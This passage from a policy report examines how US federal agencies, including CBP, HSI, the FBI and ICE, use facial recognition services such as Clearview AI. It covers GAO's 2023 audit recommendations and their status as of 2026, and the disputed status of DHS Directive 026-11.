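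HSI's 2024 account checks should apply to anyone who received access under the new contract. It is less clear which department-wide training rules still apply, because DHS has removed its face recognition policy from its website. Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* reports that DHS officials called the removal routine maintenance rather than a change of policy. In June 2025, GAO still listed as open its recommendation that DHS complete the outstanding privacy work at agencies using these services.

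### CBP returns to facial recognition services

CBP's withdrawal from outside facial recognition services lasted less than two years. On 23 June 2025 it placed two orders with Clearview AI, one worth $30,000 for the Border Patrol's Spokane sector and one worth $15,000 for its Yuma sector. Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* reports that a February 2026 contract document provided for 15 one-year licences at a total of $225,000, or $15,000 each.

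The 15 licences are for Border Patrol intelligence units and the National Targeting Center, where analysts assess travellers and cargo for possible threats. CBP plans to use the service for "tactical targeting" and to analyse networks of people. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project concludes that the contract makes face search part of analysts' daily intelligence work, rather than reserving it for investigations. GAO examined a narrower use, support for other agencies' criminal cases.

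Under the contract, Clearview AI must send CBP a monthly record of each user's name, logins and total number of searches. CBP should therefore now have the kind of figures it could not give GAO in 2023, at least for this service. The records could also show whether staff "rarely" search for faces when a service offers little else. People outside the agency would learn the totals only if CBP published them or gave them to an auditor.

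The compulsory course that CBP created after the audit should cover the new users, since it applies to any facial recognition service. It is unclear whether the Border Patrol's licence holders have taken it, or whether CBP has completed a privacy review. Under the contract, CBP may need to do an initial review, then a fuller assessment if that review shows one is needed. Biometric Update found no public assessment specific to Clearview AI, but DHS does not usually publish initial reviews, and CBP may have decided that its existing assessments were sufficient. The contract also requires contractor staff with access to sensitive data to sign nondisclosure agreements. CBP's contract with Marinus Analytics had the same requirement, but CBP did not enforce it.

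Clearview AI has also gained users at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which is part of the Interior Department and was outside GAO's 2023 audit. In September 2026 the department announced plans to buy six accounts for cases involving missing and murdered Indigenous people, human trafficking and child exploitation (Will, 2026, *Interior to use facial recognition AI for missing and murdered persons*). But Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found that the service had already been running at the bureau for months. The Department of the Interior's *Adapted Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes Clearview AI as a supplementary investigative tool under human oversight.

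## Civil liberties policies, reactions and the outcome of the recommendations

As of April 2023, HSI, the Marshals Service and the Secret Service had written rules on facial recognition intended to protect civil rights and civil liberties. The FBI, CBP, ATF and DEA had none. GAO used "civil liberties" to mean activities that the First Amendment protects, such as joining a protest, and "civil rights" to mean due process and other personal rights under the Constitution and federal law.

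The agencies without such rules included the heaviest user. By the author's calculation, the FBI, the DEA and ATF ran about 40,300 of the roughly 62,900 counted searches, or 64 percent. CBP ran an unknown number of additional searches.

### Rules at HSI, the Marshals Service and the Secret Service

HSI set its rules in the January 2021 memorandum that also introduced its training requirement, 19 months after staff began using Clearview AI. The memorandum allowed staff to use a service for an ongoing investigation under HSI's legal powers, or within an established HSI programme or task force whose use of facial recognition had been assessed for effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It explicitly limited the collection of probe photos of people exercising First Amendment rights.

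HSI told GAO that it narrowed its use further in November 2023, to child sexual exploitation and abuse cases and "certain authorized exceptions". HSI's 2025 Clearview AI contract also covers assaults on law enforcement officers. It is unclear whether HSI treats those cases as an exception or has since loosened the restriction.

The Marshals Service required every Clearview AI search to be directly connected to an active fugitive investigation or another authorised criminal investigation. It also told staff in its guidance that a possible match needs further research.

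The Secret Service issued its directive in April 2023, the last month of GAO's assessment. Its staff had stopped searching three years earlier, so the directive governed none of the 1,886 searches in GAO's count. A month earlier, GAO would have found rules at only two of the seven agencies. The directive limits any future searches to subjects and victims in established Secret Service investigations. Staff may use only services that the agency's Criminal Investigative Division has approved in advance, which should prevent further free trials without headquarters' knowledge.

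GAO established that these rules existed. It did not test whether individual searches complied with them.

### The agencies' defence of general guidance

Officials at the other four agencies replied that general rules already protected people's rights. The FBI cited the Attorney General's guidelines for its domestic operations and its own investigations guide, which both apply to all investigative methods, including facial recognition. One FBI unit also had a list of best practices that covered civil rights, and officials said they were drafting a policy for the whole bureau. ATF and the DEA, which had stopped using the services, also pointed to general guidance.

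CBP cited a May 2019 DHS memorandum on activities that the First Amendment protects. Under the memorandum, staff may collect, keep or use information about such activities only if the person has consented, a federal statute expressly authorises it, or the information is relevant to a criminal, civil or administrative matter under a law that DHS enforces.

This defence is partly convincing, because a rule that limits whom agents may investigate also limits whose faces they have reason to search for. GAO did not evaluate the general guidance, so its finding does not show that the four agencies left people unprotected. But the third condition in the DHS memorandum is broad, since DHS enforces many laws and a photo taken at a protest could be relevant to one of them.

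GAO responded to the Justice Department that facial recognition may raise issues that existing policy did not address. As an example, it cited the department's own officials, who in September 2022 were considering whether to state in their planned policy if a possible match alone is enough to support a search warrant application.

To get a warrant, an investigator must show a judge probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. A possible match may be only a lookalike, so an investigator who applied for a warrant based on the match alone could end up searching a stranger's home. In the Philadelphia arson case, investigators had supporting evidence from social media before they sought a warrant. General rules on when to open a case give investigators little help in deciding how much weight to give a resemblance. Justice Department officials were still debating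 that question, which weakens their argument that existing guidance was enough.

Specific rules could also matter for protests. ATF, the FBI and the Marshals Service reported using facial recognition between May and August 2020 in criminal investigations related to the unrest after police killed George Floyd in Minneapolis. All three told GAO that they had searched only for people suspected of breaking the law. CBP reported running searches on an internal system at another agency's request after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. ATF and the FBI had no rules specific to facial recognition on how staff should treat bystanders and peaceful protesters who appeared in the same footage as a suspect.

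### Reactions to the audit

Both departments agreed with all ten recommendations. DHS set out its planned steps in a letter, while the Justice Department sent only technical comments. A Justice Department spokesperson later said the department was reviewing the audit, according to Axios' *Feds need rules for using facial recognition tech*.

Axios reported the findings alongside false arrests elsewhere in the country. A Black man spent nearly a week in a Georgia jail after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect in a New Orleans robbery, according to his lawyer. The man said he had never been to Louisiana. Training is supposed to reduce the risk of such errors. Axios did not connect the case to any of the seven agencies, and GAO had not looked for wrongful arrests in the agencies' work.

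Nate Freed Wessler, a deputy director at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told the Atlanta station WSB-TV that the agencies were "playing with fire". He argued that the technology makes mistakes even in good conditions, and more with poor images such as those from surveillance cameras. He also argued that police could use it to record who attends a protest. Better training might reduce mistakes, but it would not address the monitoring of protesters, which becomes a bigger problem as the technology gets more accurate.

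The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy and civil rights group, wanted President Biden to ban federal law enforcement from using facial recognition. In a statement by S.T.O.P. (2023), its executive director, Albert Fox Cahn, called the technology "racist and dystopian" and incompatible with Biden's promises on racial justice. GAO's findings do not settle the case for a ban, because GAO did not measure the accuracy of the services or their effects on different racial groups. Its recommendations assume that agencies will go on using the services, and training staff would do little to answer the objection that the technology itself is discriminatory.

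In March 2024, GAO testified to the US Commission on Civil Rights, a federal body that studies discrimination and advises Congress and the president. GAO reported that, as of February, the agencies had not carried out its recommendations on training or privacy. This understated their progress. The FBI had finalised its directive requiring training in December 2023, and the Justice Department told GAO that it had not had time to include everything it had done in its comments on the testimony. GAO did report that the Marshals Service had finished the initial privacy review that was still incomplete in April 2023.

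### DHS's Directive 026-11

DHS began work on a department-wide policy in May 2022. It first expected to finish in June 2023, then told GAO in August that it would need until the end of December. But it issued Directive 026-11 on 11 September 2023, one day before GAO publicly released the audit. Because DHS already had a plan and a target date, GAO did not make a recommendation to DHS about civil liberties rules.

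The directive answered part of the question that the Justice Department was still debating. DHS staff may not act solely on a facial recognition identification in criminal investigations or in civil enforcement, which includes immigration cases. Trained human examiners must compare the faces before staff take any enforcement action on a possible match. The directive also has rules on testing the technology and approving new uses. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*, the directive prohibits using the technology for "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring" or to target people for exercising their constitutional rights.

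In January 2025 DHS published a report on its facial recognition programmes, including their accuracy and privacy protections (ID Tech, *DHS Report Details Accuracy Rates in Federal Facial Recognition Programs*, 2025). The directive was still on the department's website on 14 February but disappeared shortly afterwards. DHS now marks the page as archived content.

PCLOB staff noticed the removal while studying how the Transportation Security Administration uses facial recognition at airports. In a May 2025 report, they wrote that DHS had not clarified whether the directive still applied to its agencies. They recommended that DHS either restore and publicly affirm the directive or issue a similar one, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. A DHS spokesperson told Biometric Update that the removal was website maintenance and that such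 changes "do not represent a change in policy". If that is accurate, the directive remains in force.

In November 2025, 25 organisations, including the ACLU and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, asked the department's chief privacy officer to confirm that. Their letter, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), called the directive the "most recent, known DHS policy" and asked for any policy that had replaced it.

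Illinois and Chicago, by contrast, alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that DHS had rescinded the directive on or before 14 February 2025. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project last recorded it as available on that date, so the allegation may rest on the directive's removal rather than on a separate rescission order. A complaint that EPIC (2026) published in July also treats the directive as rescinded, in a section on policies that had constrained surveillance of protesters.

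Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the Illinois case without settling whether DHS rescinded the directive. She found that the plaintiffs had filed too late and had not shown standing, meaning an injury of their own sufficient to bring the claim. They have until 1 February 2027 to refile, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026).

As of early December 2026, the directive's status remains in dispute. It may still bind staff, since taking a document off a website does not cancel it and internal rules can apply without being public. DHS could have ended the uncertainty by telling PCLOB staff that the directive still applied, and its failure to do so makes the directive hard to rely on as a safeguard. CBP's compulsory course, one of the improvements that followed GAO's audit, teaches staff the DHS directives on authorised use, and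 it is unclear which version of those rules the course now covers.

### What the directive would restrict

ICE agents use the Mobile Fortify app to photograph people in the street and check their identity and immigration status. The app searches government databases rather than Clearview AI's gallery. Those databases contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). People cannot decline a scan, and the government keeps the photos for 15 years, even those of US citizens, according to an internal document described in 404 Media's *You Can’t Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE’s Facial Recognition App*.

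Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had described a match in the app as a "definitive determination" of immigration status that outweighs even a birth certificate. Detaining people on that basis would violate the directive. Agents would also find it difficult to meet the requirement for human examiners during a street stop, unless they could send the images to an examiner and wait for an answer.

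The directive would not necessarily prevent the scan itself. Illinois and Chicago describe agents stopping two teenagers on bicycles near a high school. One said he was 16 and a US citizen but did not have his school ID with him. An agent asked, "Can you do facial?", and another pointed a phone at the boy's face. The directive sets no higher threshold for scanning children and does not require a parent's consent, as Biometric Update notes. Its ban on indiscriminate monitoring might apply if agents scanned everyone they met, but it less clearly covers a single stop.

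In September 2025, Senators Durbin, Markey and Wyden joined other Democrats in a letter asking ICE to stop using the app and explain its legal basis and privacy protections. The three senators were among the seven members of Congress who had requested GAO's audit.

### The Justice Department's interim policy

The Justice Department set up a working group on facial recognition in February 2022, three months before DHS did. In March 2022 Congress directed the department to develop ethical policies for the technology. In November 2022 officials expected to have a policy within months, and in March 2023 they expected one shortly.

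In April 2023, Justice Department officials changed course and decided to hold their draft facial recognition policy until a National Academy of Sciences study and a review by several agencies were finished. President Biden had ordered both in May 2022. The department was supposed to sign a contract for the study by November 2022, but by April 2023 it had identified funding without awarding it, so the study had not begun. GAO accepted that the study might improve the policy, but objected that the department's agencies were still running searches while they waited and that the department had no schedule for finishing the policy. In recommendation 10, GAO therefore asked for a plan with dates.

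The department issued an interim policy in December 2023. It told GAO that each of its agencies using facial recognition must create training and qualification requirements suited to its work. Only staff who meet those requirements may use the technology or approve its use. GAO had not seen the policy when it testified in March 2024, but later closed recommendation 10 based on the policy.

The closure is fair, because GAO had requested only a plan and the department produced a policy. It is harder to tell from the closure how well people are now protected, because GAO lists the policy's topics, including scope, training, privacy and risks to civil rights, but does not quote its rules. The list does not show whether the department settled the search warrant question, or whether the interim policy is still in force three years later.

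### The unfinished privacy work

Four recommendations concerned privacy, two for each department. In recommendations 6 and 8, the GAO asked the departments to complete the missing reviews and assessments at agencies still using the services, and to correct documents that contained errors. In recommendations 7 and 9, it asked them to find out why agencies had not followed the rules and fix the causes.

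The second pair of recommendations mattered because the causes GAO had found, such as officials not recognising photos as personal information, were not specific to one service. An agency could complete all its overdue paperwork for Clearview AI and still make the same mistakes with the next service it tried.

DHS completed its evaluation in April 2024. Its chief privacy officer, civil rights officer and information security officer reviewed how CBP, HSI and the Secret Service had handled the privacy requirements, identified the failings and listed remedies. DHS officials were still working on the privacy paperwork in June 2025, so recommendation 8 stayed open.

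Recommendation 7 calls for the Justice Department to evaluate what went wrong and take action to correct it. The department has completed neither task. It told GAO that its privacy officials continue to work with the agencies on outstanding requirements and compliance, but GAO did not consider this enough to close the recommendation. As of January 2026, the department had given no date for finishing either task.

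By August 2026, GAO had closed seven of the ten recommendations. The three still open all concern privacy. GAO closed the seven based on steps the agencies took between September 2023 and June 2024. Its entries for them contain no later checks, so a closed recommendation does not guarantee that the resulting rule still applies.

| No. | Addressed to | What GAO asked for | Status | Latest step recorded |
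|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ICE | Periodic checks that HSI users have completed training | Closed | Annual account reviews introduced, June 2024 |
| 2 | FBI | Clear information for two internal review bodies on whether training was required | Closed | Both bodies worked on the FBI's new directive, officials said in April 2024 |
| 3 | FBI | A training requirement for users | Closed | Directive finalised, December 2023 |
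| 4 | CBP | A measure of how much staff used the services for other agencies' criminal cases | Closed | Services expired, September 2023; staff told to stop using them |
| 5 | CBP | An assessment of whether training would benefit those staff | Closed | Compulsory online course created |
| 6 | DOJ | Completion of outstanding privacy work | Open | No completion date given, January 2026 |
| 7 | DOJ | An evaluation of privacy compliance, and remedies for any failings | Open | No completion date given, January 2026 |
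| 8 | DHS | Completion of outstanding privacy work | Open | Work continuing, June 2025 |
| 9 | DHS | An evaluation of privacy compliance, and remedies for any failings | Closed | Review completed, April 2024 |
| 10 | DOJ | A plan with dates for issuing a facial recognition policy | Closed | Interim policy issued, December 2023 |

*The ten recommendations and their status on GAO's website in August 2026.*
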